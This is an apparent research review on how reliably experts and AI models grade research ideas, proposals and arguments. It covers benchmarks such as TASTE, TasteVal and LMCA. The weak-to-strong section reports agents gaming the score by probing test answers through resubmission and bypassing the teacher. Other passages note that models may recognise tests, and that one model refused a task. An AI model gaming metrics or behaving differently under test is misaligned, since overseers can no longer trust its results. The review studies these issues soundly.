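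Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 difficult pairs. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, while guessing would be right on half. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 64.4 percent.

The experts were right on 22 of the 45 pairs and the model on 29. With so few pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be 60 percent and the model's lead could partly be luck. The model's accuracy of 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much more precise, but the experts judged only the 45 pairs.

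The experts agreed with their group's majority 75 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement between conference committees. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote helps decide it. The experts therefore agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and their shared opinion was no more accurate than a coin toss.

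The trained model could have been using a shortcut, such as picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues checked whether it was less accurate when the older or the shorter idea had won, and whether adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea misled it. Length had a slight effect, and the other two cues had little. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the trained model was right 81 percent of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 percent when it pointed to the loser. It probably relied on such cues a little, but none of them explains most of its accuracy.

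The model was tested on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen. It was right on 21 of 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The model chose the better idea in 77.1 percent of pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. Both teams showed their models each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model guessing afresh each time would therefore score 25 percent. GPT-4.1 without special training scored about 52 percent in Wen and colleagues'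 study, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, although they describe it as no better than chance.

One version of the small model scored 67.5 percent on Wen and colleagues' test set without further training. But on recent pairs from outside language processing, the best version scored 49 percent and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. The small model's original training and test pairs came from the same years and largely the same leaderboards, so it may partly have learned which kinds of method were winning then. Almost all versions also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

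Current models can make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine learning programs, then asked five models to predict each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether the score would improve or worsen, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea it ranked highest would give about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea. These figures may be too high, because half of the proposals came from prompts that asked for a change that would make the score worse. Spotting those may be easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help.

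Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. But even an ideal forecaster would appear to do this when outcomes are partly unpredictable, because sensible predictions are less extreme than results. By their figures, each extra unit of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted corresponded to about 0.8 units of actual improvement. Anyone using its predictions to plan experiments should therefore expect somewhat smaller effects than predicted, as with social scientists' forecasts.

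### Grading ideas before and after the experiments

The studies of paired ideas only tested predictions of which one would win. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested something closer to ordinary grading. Experts had already reviewed research ideas written by people or by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and wrote short papers. New reviewers graded the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

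| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on every measure before the studies were run, but lower on all of them afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, which is good evidence that their early lead was misleading. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

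In most cases, an idea's score before the experiments was also only weakly correlated with its score afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Random differences between reviewers would weaken any such correlation, but they wouldn't make one group's scores fall so much further than the other's.

The written reviews help to explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and graded how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see disappointing results, missing comparisons with other methods and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer was excited that an AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Researchers dropped a human study from six AI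 ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

All 43 ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so today's AI ideas might hold up better. *IdeaTaste*, published in November 2026, used newer models as well, but it had no second stage. Eleven reviewers graded 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers from 2026, without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, *IdeaTaste* reports an average expected success of 50 for the AI proposals and 71 for the papers, and presentation scores of 58 and 63.

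Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so expected success is itself a forecast. Reviewers could also partly tell which documents were AI-written. They guessed AI authorship in 86 percent of their reviews of AI proposals and 39 percent of their reviews of human papers, and suspicion may have lowered some scores. They were most pessimistic about AI proposals that resembled no human paper from 2026, which trailed by 26 points on expected success, compared with 15 for those that resembled one. *IdeaTaste* treats this as evidence that the unusual proposals are weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but forecasts of this kind did badly in Si and colleagues' study, and reviewers may simply distrust unfamiliar ideas.

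### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgment against experimental results, whereas TASTE scores it against experts' preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two.

TasteVal has eight tasks, covering work such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The person or AI model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the attempt has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. Every researcher uses the same coding agent, so differences in the final score should come mainly from the choice of experiments.

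Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

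compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the model first reaches that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2, so the model chose its experiments well enough to halve the computing time. If the model instead finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert first reaches that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

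Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between tasks, and the model refused to attempt one of the eight. The comparison was demanding in that it set the model's average performance against the best human attempt. The model cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

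A high multiplier doesn't require much foresight, because a researcher can also save computing time by learning quickly from experiments that fail. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the highest accuracy that random variation in the experiments would allow.

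The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately built the tasks for quick feedback, with scoring that typically takes under ten minutes. In Hogarth's terms, this is a kind learning environment. They also tried hiding the scoring rule and all interim scores on four tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. No experts attempted the harder version, so it isn't clear whether people would cope better.

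Doing well on these tasks also required little invention. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Most submissions combined published methods, which might not be enough for a problem that existing methods can't solve.

### What a benchmark gain leaves out

Experts seem to predict results best when the options differ visibly. They correctly predicted about three-quarters of replications. Around half of the original findings failed to replicate, and a weak p-value gave some warning of which ones would. In the hard pairs of AI ideas, both ideas came from published research and the descriptions gave few obvious clues, so the task was more like choosing between two good grant applications. In social science, seniority and specialist knowledge did little to identify the better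 forecasters. Past accuracy was more useful, because some people on the platform DellaVigna and Vivalt studied were consistently more accurate across studies.

Benchmarks make it easy to keep such records for AI researchers, but only for some kinds of research. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed to understand or rethink something, since these don't produce a winning method. That rule might have excluded the discovery that training on insecure code makes models misaligned in other ways, though that finding changed what alignment researchers worried about. TasteVal starts from a problem someone else has chosen, while a funder also has to decide which problems are worth solving.

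In alignment research, a model's score can rise without any improvement in what the test is meant to measure. A reviewer might correctly predict that a training method will raise a model's score on an honesty test, but the method might do so only by teaching the model to recognise the test.

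## Direct measurements of people grading alignment proposals and arguments

Alignment research rarely produces a result that shows whether a grader was right, but researchers can still measure whether experienced graders agree. One team has measured this for research proposals, and another for the kind of argument that conceptual alignment research depends on.

### How TASTE measured agreement

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently graded each set of three, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs. Each researcher then revised their scores and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

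Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Researchers in different pairs had not discussed those proposals with each other, so talking could raise agreement only by leading separate pairs to the same view. This is a stricter test than agreement within a group. Among NIH reviewers, agreement rose within panels but not between them.

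The figures below show how often two researchers gave the higher overall score to the same proposal in a pair. They exclude pairs that either researcher scored as a tie, so guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. Ties are easy to produce on this scale because about 72 percent of all overall scores were a 2 or a 3. Two scores drawn at random would match about 30 percent of the time.

| Preferences compared with the other pair's | Comparisons | Agreement |
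|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |

Discussion by itself did not bring the pairs closer, and their overall agreement afterwards was no better than chance. Only strongly confident judgments made after discussion clearly beat chance, with 68 percent agreement across 58 comparisons. That would be about 2.7 standard errors above chance if the comparisons were independent, but the same people and proposals appear repeatedly, and this was the highest of six combinations of confidence and stage. Medium-confidence judgments after discussion agreed only 42 percent of the time, which is presumably bad luck and shows how much such figures can vary.

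Baig and colleagues think discussion added something that averaging would not. When they averaged a confident researcher's original score with the partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57 percent, compared with 68 percent after the two had talked. That gap is little more than one standard error. Discussion may also have raised agreement by changing who was confident. A researcher whose partner raised a good objection could keep the same preference but become less confident in it, which would leave the clearer cases in the "strong" group. This would help a funder decide which grades to trust, but it wouldn't mean that discussion had made anyone a better judge.

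### Why the researchers disagreed

The AI model attributed 23 percent of the 129 disagreements, the largest group, to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. It attributed another 21 percent to different weights given to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project.

About a third of the cases had more ordinary causes. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work; and in 6 percent, both found the text confusing. Better writing and a short conversation could fix many of these, but would do less about the two largest causes.

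### From 53 to 77 percent

Baig and colleagues built a benchmark for AI models from pairs of proposals. They kept a pair only if a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. Very few pairs for the same question met this test, so they also paired proposals for different questions.

Often no other researcher had graded the same two proposals as the first researcher, so Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score for each proposal from people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Suppose the first researcher gave proposal X a 4 and proposal Y a 2. Drawn scores of 3 for X and 2 for Y count as agreement because they also rank X higher. Two 3s count as a tie and are excluded.

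This left 166 pairs, but a few proposals appeared in many of them, including one that appeared in 40. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs from 50 of the 135 proposals. Estimated agreement was 77 percent on 85 of these pairs. The other seven produced only ties, and counting them as half right would lower the estimate to about 75 percent.

The estimate depends a lot on how one trims the data. When Baig and colleagues made most of the cuts at random, it ranged from 70 to 82 percent. Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70 percent, based on 52 pairs. In a summary of the work, they also report a more conventional check that uses only pairs another researcher had graded in full. That check gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

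All these figures exclude close comparisons. They suggest that when one safety researcher is sure a proposal is much better than another, a colleague will usually agree. Funders more often have to choose between two decent proposals, and the unfiltered figure of 53 percent is a better guide to that choice.

The filters also gave a few people most of the influence. One researcher supplied 41 percent of the benchmark's preferences, and three of the ten supplied 86 percent, although the others helped check them. Baig and colleagues collected grades for 24 more questions but left them out, partly because agreement there was much lower. Leaving them out makes sense for a benchmark, which needs stable answers, but it makes the field look more united than it is.

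In another exercise, researchers compared AI-written proposals with human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good. They had not discussed the proposals or rated their confidence.

### How AI models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, picking the preferred proposal in 60 percent of the pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59 percent, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is not very reliable.

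The models erred partly because they rated proposals higher for answering the research question, despite instructions to judge the idea itself. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of pairs written for different questions but on only 31 percent of the 18 pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from five leading models, their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

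### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to questions that have no accessible answer. Raters for the dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), judge how much a critique damages a short text that defends a position, without having to decide whether the position is true. For example, it is hard to say whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people on both sides can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a version of the theory that covers only finite cases.

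The first release contained 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rated all but five critiques, and five other people rated fewer.

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

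Critique A, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Critique B is an objection to the second premise, which does imply a moral claim. If all her beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The table shows how three raters scored the two critiques.

| Score | What the rater judges | Critique A | Critique B |
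|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0–0.1 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0–0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 0.9–1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1 | 1 |
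| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0–0.05 | 0.95–1 |

Claude Opus 4, one of the AI models in the first tests, gave critique A an overall score of 0.9.

The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength. A critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends starts at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Raters then adjust the score for insight, clarity and errors. They often disagreed about whether a critique was central but weak or strong but peripheral, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of centrality and strength.

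The rubric also settles in advance many questions that raters could disagree about. Raters have to read the position fairly literally. If the position is ambiguous, they mainly consider the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest. An appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, gets no credit for strength.

### The rating test

To measure agreement between raters, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. Everyone was told to change a rating only for a reason, and not because others disagreed.

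Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on the overall score. Zero means the ratings are identical. Before discussion, individual raters' scores were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average. Afterwards they were 0.058 to 0.069 away, while those of GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, were 0.169 away. The comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each one's final ratings are part of the average.

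Some of the improvement came without discussion. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her own, with the judgments of the best AI models at hand. This reduced the distance between her ratings and the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077, most of her total improvement. She felt that rereading had helped much more than the AI judgments.

Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, all raters were within 0.3 of each other in nearly all of these cases. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about its strength. Cooper and colleagues had hoped to see this, though it is a single case.

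Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about the claim that people without money are no less free, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique of this claim compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison. Such intuitions are a weak basis for a grade, since philosophers' own intuitions shift with the order and wording of cases.

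The third dispute was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Under the rubric, a critique gets little credit for a point that anyone defending the position would obviously have considered. The raters couldn't agree on how far that applied here, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

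### The enlarged dataset and its ceiling

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The totals imply that more than half of the critiques have only one rating.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the new version scores a model by taking the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, then multiplying by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with ideal judgment would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. This limit corresponds to the square root of the ratings' reliability, which implies a reliability of about 0.85², or 0.72, compared with an average of 0.34 for a single journal review.

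LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests, DTBench and ACCoRD, make up 20 percent each. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent of them right. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, the answers shouldn't rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone.

Noise in LMCA limits the highest possible score on the whole index to about 91. In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach LMCA's ceiling in about a year. The evaluator METR has already used the dataset in its preliminary tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

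### Why arguments produced more agreement

If scores are roughly normal, TASTE's 53 percent agreement on pairs of proposals corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between two researchers, far below the 0.72 implied for LMCA. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of LMCA's ratings are averages and some were revised after discussion. But even before discussion, LMCA's raters were closer to their eventual consensus than GPT-5 was, while TASTE's researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by guessing.

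LMCA's narrower question probably accounts for much of the gap in agreement. Its raters can read both the critique and its target, so they don't have to forecast anything. In TASTE, the largest source of disagreement was different expectations about facts. LMCA's rubric also specifies how to combine the parts of a grade. TASTE's instructions gave some advice on balancing the research question against the approach, but left researchers to decide how to weigh importance against novelty.

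LMCA also contains more obvious cases than TASTE, whose proposals had survived several rounds of selection. AI models wrote many of LMCA's weak critiques, and the team's long critiques are almost always strong. LMCA's raters, too, found the middle of the scale hard, and sometimes could find no concrete reason for differences in strength in the range from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Time seems to matter less than one might expect. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes, about as long as TASTE's researchers had to read a proposal. LMCA's raters had longer to talk, at about nine minutes per critique compared with four per proposal in TASTE. The extra discussion time can help explain the close agreement at the end of the rating test, but not the agreement before anyone had spoken.

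The most important difference may be who the raters were. Four of LMCA's six raters created the dataset, and they presumably shared an idea of what makes an argument good before they wrote it into the rubric. TASTE's ten researchers were recruits working from someone else's instructions. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. One could test this by giving the same 52 critiques and the rubric to philosophers who have never worked with the team.

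### Agreement without a criterion

Neither dataset has an independent measure of whether the experts' judgments are correct. Baig and colleagues report an estimated "accuracy" of 77 percent for expert researchers, but this figure is how often researchers agree with a colleague's preference. In LMCA, a model gets a perfect score by reproducing the experts' ratings, so a model whose ratings reflected a flaw the experts had all missed would lose points.

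Baig and colleagues asked AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to complete. The researchers' preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' ratings of novelty, but only at 0.07 to 0.23 with their ratings of importance. The models' own preferences followed importance closely and novelty hardly at all. Perhaps the researchers could see which ideas were worth pursuing and the models couldn't, or perhaps the researchers gave too much credit for novelty, but the models score lower on TASTE in either case.

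LMCA has one partial safeguard. For the first release, Cooper rechecked the critiques on which she disagreed most with the best AI judges, so a good argument from a model can correct a human mistake. But rechecking only these cases could also pull the ratings towards the models' opinions and make the models look better than they are.

ACCoRD can expose some errors even when the correct answer isn't known, as the framing experiments did with philosophers, but a model could still give consistent answers that are all wrong.

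### Training an AI judge on expert ratings

The ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment that trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, to predict an expert's rating as a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning first. The training penalized near misses less than large errors because the expert's rating is itself uncertain.

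They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data, each time testing the judge on critiques it had not seen. Training on only a few hundred rated critiques closed about half of the gap in ranking error between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the gain came from learning to reject bad critiques. In one of the five tests, the original model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29 percent of the AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10 percent of the human-written critiques rated that low. After training, it gave no critique in either group such a high score.

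The judge could have achieved this by learning to penalise the way AI models write. To check, the experimenters reworded the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained judge doing worse than the original model in two of the five tests. The experimenters tried longer training on only one division of the data, where it cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin. These checks make it unlikely that the judge just memorised phrases, though it could still be relying on cues that survive rewording and translation.

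A judge of this kind can inherit the errors of the person it copies, just as a formula copied from a clinician can. One person rated nearly all of LMCA's critiques. The next step would be to train other models to write arguments that the judge scores highly. The experimenters expect those models to look for weaknesses in the judge instead of reasoning better. If the judge learned a weakness from the person it copies, that person might not notice when a model exploits it.

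## Which conditions hold for people who evaluate alignment work

Evaluating alignment work involves several tasks, and experience can teach some of them much better than others. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgment are stable cues and enough feedback to learn them. The table applies these conditions to six of the tasks. The numbers of cases are rough guesses for one experienced researcher. The last column is mostly a prediction from the theory, because nobody has measured how accurate people are at the last three tasks in alignment research.

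| Task | Are the cues stable? | How fast and clear is feedback? | Is it selective? | Cases one person sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Yes | Immediate if a program can check it, otherwise slower but clear | Hardly | Hundreds | Trust the check, but ask whether the theorem is about the right thing |
| Checking an experiment's method | Mostly | Clear if someone repeats the experiment, but reviewers seldom hear | Yes, towards published work | Hundreds | Reviewers can learn this, but ordinary reviewing teaches it slowly |
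| Judging whether a technique works on current models | For a while, until models change | Hours to months, and clear about the metric | Partly | Dozens | Trust results that hold up on new data and under attack |
| Choosing among proposals | Unclear | Years, and ambiguous | Strongly | Dozens, few with outcomes | Reject clearly weak proposals, but don't rely on the ranking of good ones |
| Judging an argument about future systems | Unclear | Usually none before the decision | Yes, towards claims that become testable | Many arguments, few outcomes | Trust checks of the logic more than opinions about the premises |
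| Combining evidence into an overall safety assessment | Not reliably, since each new system may differ | Late, ambiguous and possibly catastrophic | Yes, towards systems that someone releases | A handful | Experience gives little reason to trust the estimate |

### Proofs and experiments

Whether a step in a proof is valid doesn't depend on the subject, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose are riskier, and Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written proofs that were compelling but false. Still, once someone points to a faulty step, other mathematicians can usually confirm the error, so people who check proofs get clear feedback.

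A proof can't show that its theorem is about the right thing. Someone might prove that an AI system never deceives its users, under a formal definition of deception. Skill at checking proofs doesn't help much with the conceptual question of whether that definition captures what people mean by deception.

Experiments also give reviewers good cues. A missing control condition or a result from a single run is a warning sign in almost any study. AI experiments are fairly easy to repeat, so a reviewer could often find out within days whether a suspicion was right. But reviewers rarely find out. The *BMJ*'s reviewers caught less than a third of the planted errors, and they would not have known what they had missed if the journal hadn't been running an experiment.

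Some of what reviewers have learned may also stop being useful when AI agents run the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so an experienced reviewer might not think to check file names.

### Broken defences against altered images

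Research on image classifiers in 2018 shows how quickly people can get feedback on their judgments of whether a technique works. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier gets it wrong. The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Researchers proposed many defences that seemed to stop such attacks.

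In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR that year. The papers claimed that each defence would work even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, which stopped the usual attack, but altered images that would fool the classifier still existed.

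Some defences, for example, first cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran that step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Tested on their own, the six classified at most 9 percent of the altered images correctly.

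The paper appeared at another conference only three months after ICLR, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The feedback was also unusually clear, because anyone could run the attacks. Reviewers also had useful cues to learn. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Two of them are that an attacker who can see inside the classifier does worse than one who can't, and that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make the attack succeed more often. One of the two defences that didn't rely on hiding the gradient came from a team that had already checked for all five signs.

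Later researchers used these cues. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), which proposes another defence, describes comparing attackers with and without inside access as a typical check. But according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, it became common to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they miss some cases, as Athalye and colleagues had warned they might. The case shows that conference reviewers could have learned from these cues, but none of these papers measured whether reviewers became more accurate.

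The feedback was also lopsided. One successful attack refutes a defence, but confirming a defence requires showing that no attack can succeed. Reviewers could therefore find out within months that a defence they had accepted was bad, but the most they could learn about a good one was that nobody had broken it yet. Athalye and colleagues studied accepted papers, so their results couldn't show whether reviewers had rejected any sound ones.

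### A metric with fast feedback

AI agents received even faster feedback in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had them work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents could submit results as often as they liked and receive a score called the performance gap recovered:

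performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

"Best accuracy" here means the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student is right 75 percent of the time, and the best accuracy is 80 percent, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the best accuracy.

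Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset about which chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent methods and worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked only 112 hours.

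The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing their answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified such entries.

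People had to inspect the methods to catch the ones that used shortcuts. Researchers often look for shortcuts by testing on questions that differ from the training set, but some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also passed that test. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

The best legitimate method transferred fairly well to new subjects, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it doubled the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78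 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues suspect the production trial failed because of the simple way they had extracted the large model's preferences.

A person grading such methods can quickly learn which ones raise the score. They can also learn which ones transfer, because new datasets are available and a test takes hours or days. They can't learn from these tests whether a method will help people supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, because the whole experiment is an alignment proxy for that question.

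Measuring the alignment of real products raises a similar difficulty. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, calls automated auditing Anthropic's best measure at the time, but very imperfect. In these audits, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third judges the result. The score may mislead if the tested model can tell that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to notice tests. Without that data, the model noticed tests less often and also behaved better, which is some evidence that its good scores did not come only from recognizing tests.

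### Choosing among proposals

The weak-to-strong study also offers a little evidence about how well specialists predict results in their own field. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of their expectations were right, so we can't calculate their accuracy.

They also found that many ideas that sounded principled in advance didn't work. In ordinary funding, a grader would rarely learn that about a rejected idea, because nobody would try it. Funders often wait years for results from the ideas they support, and then have to decide how much the results matter. Before discussion, the safety researchers in TASTE agreed on only 53 percent of their preferences between proposals, so there may be few cues they all recognise.

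Aaron Scher, in *Note on something from the superalignment section*, suggests that people may still feel they are good at evaluating alignment work because they remember correctly judging terrible papers to be terrible. This doesn't show that they can tell an adequate paper from a great one. As with grant applications, experts are probably more useful for removing weak work than for ranking good work.

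Cheap AI agents could make the feedback less selective. A team that can test hundreds of ideas doesn't have to reject as many in advance, and Wen and colleagues note that their agents automatically record failures as well as successes. They also question whether research taste is necessary if agents can try a wide enough variety of ideas. It may not be for problems with a good metric, but someone still had to decide that weak-to-strong supervision was worth studying, and we can't judge that choice from the agents' scores.

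### Arguments about future systems

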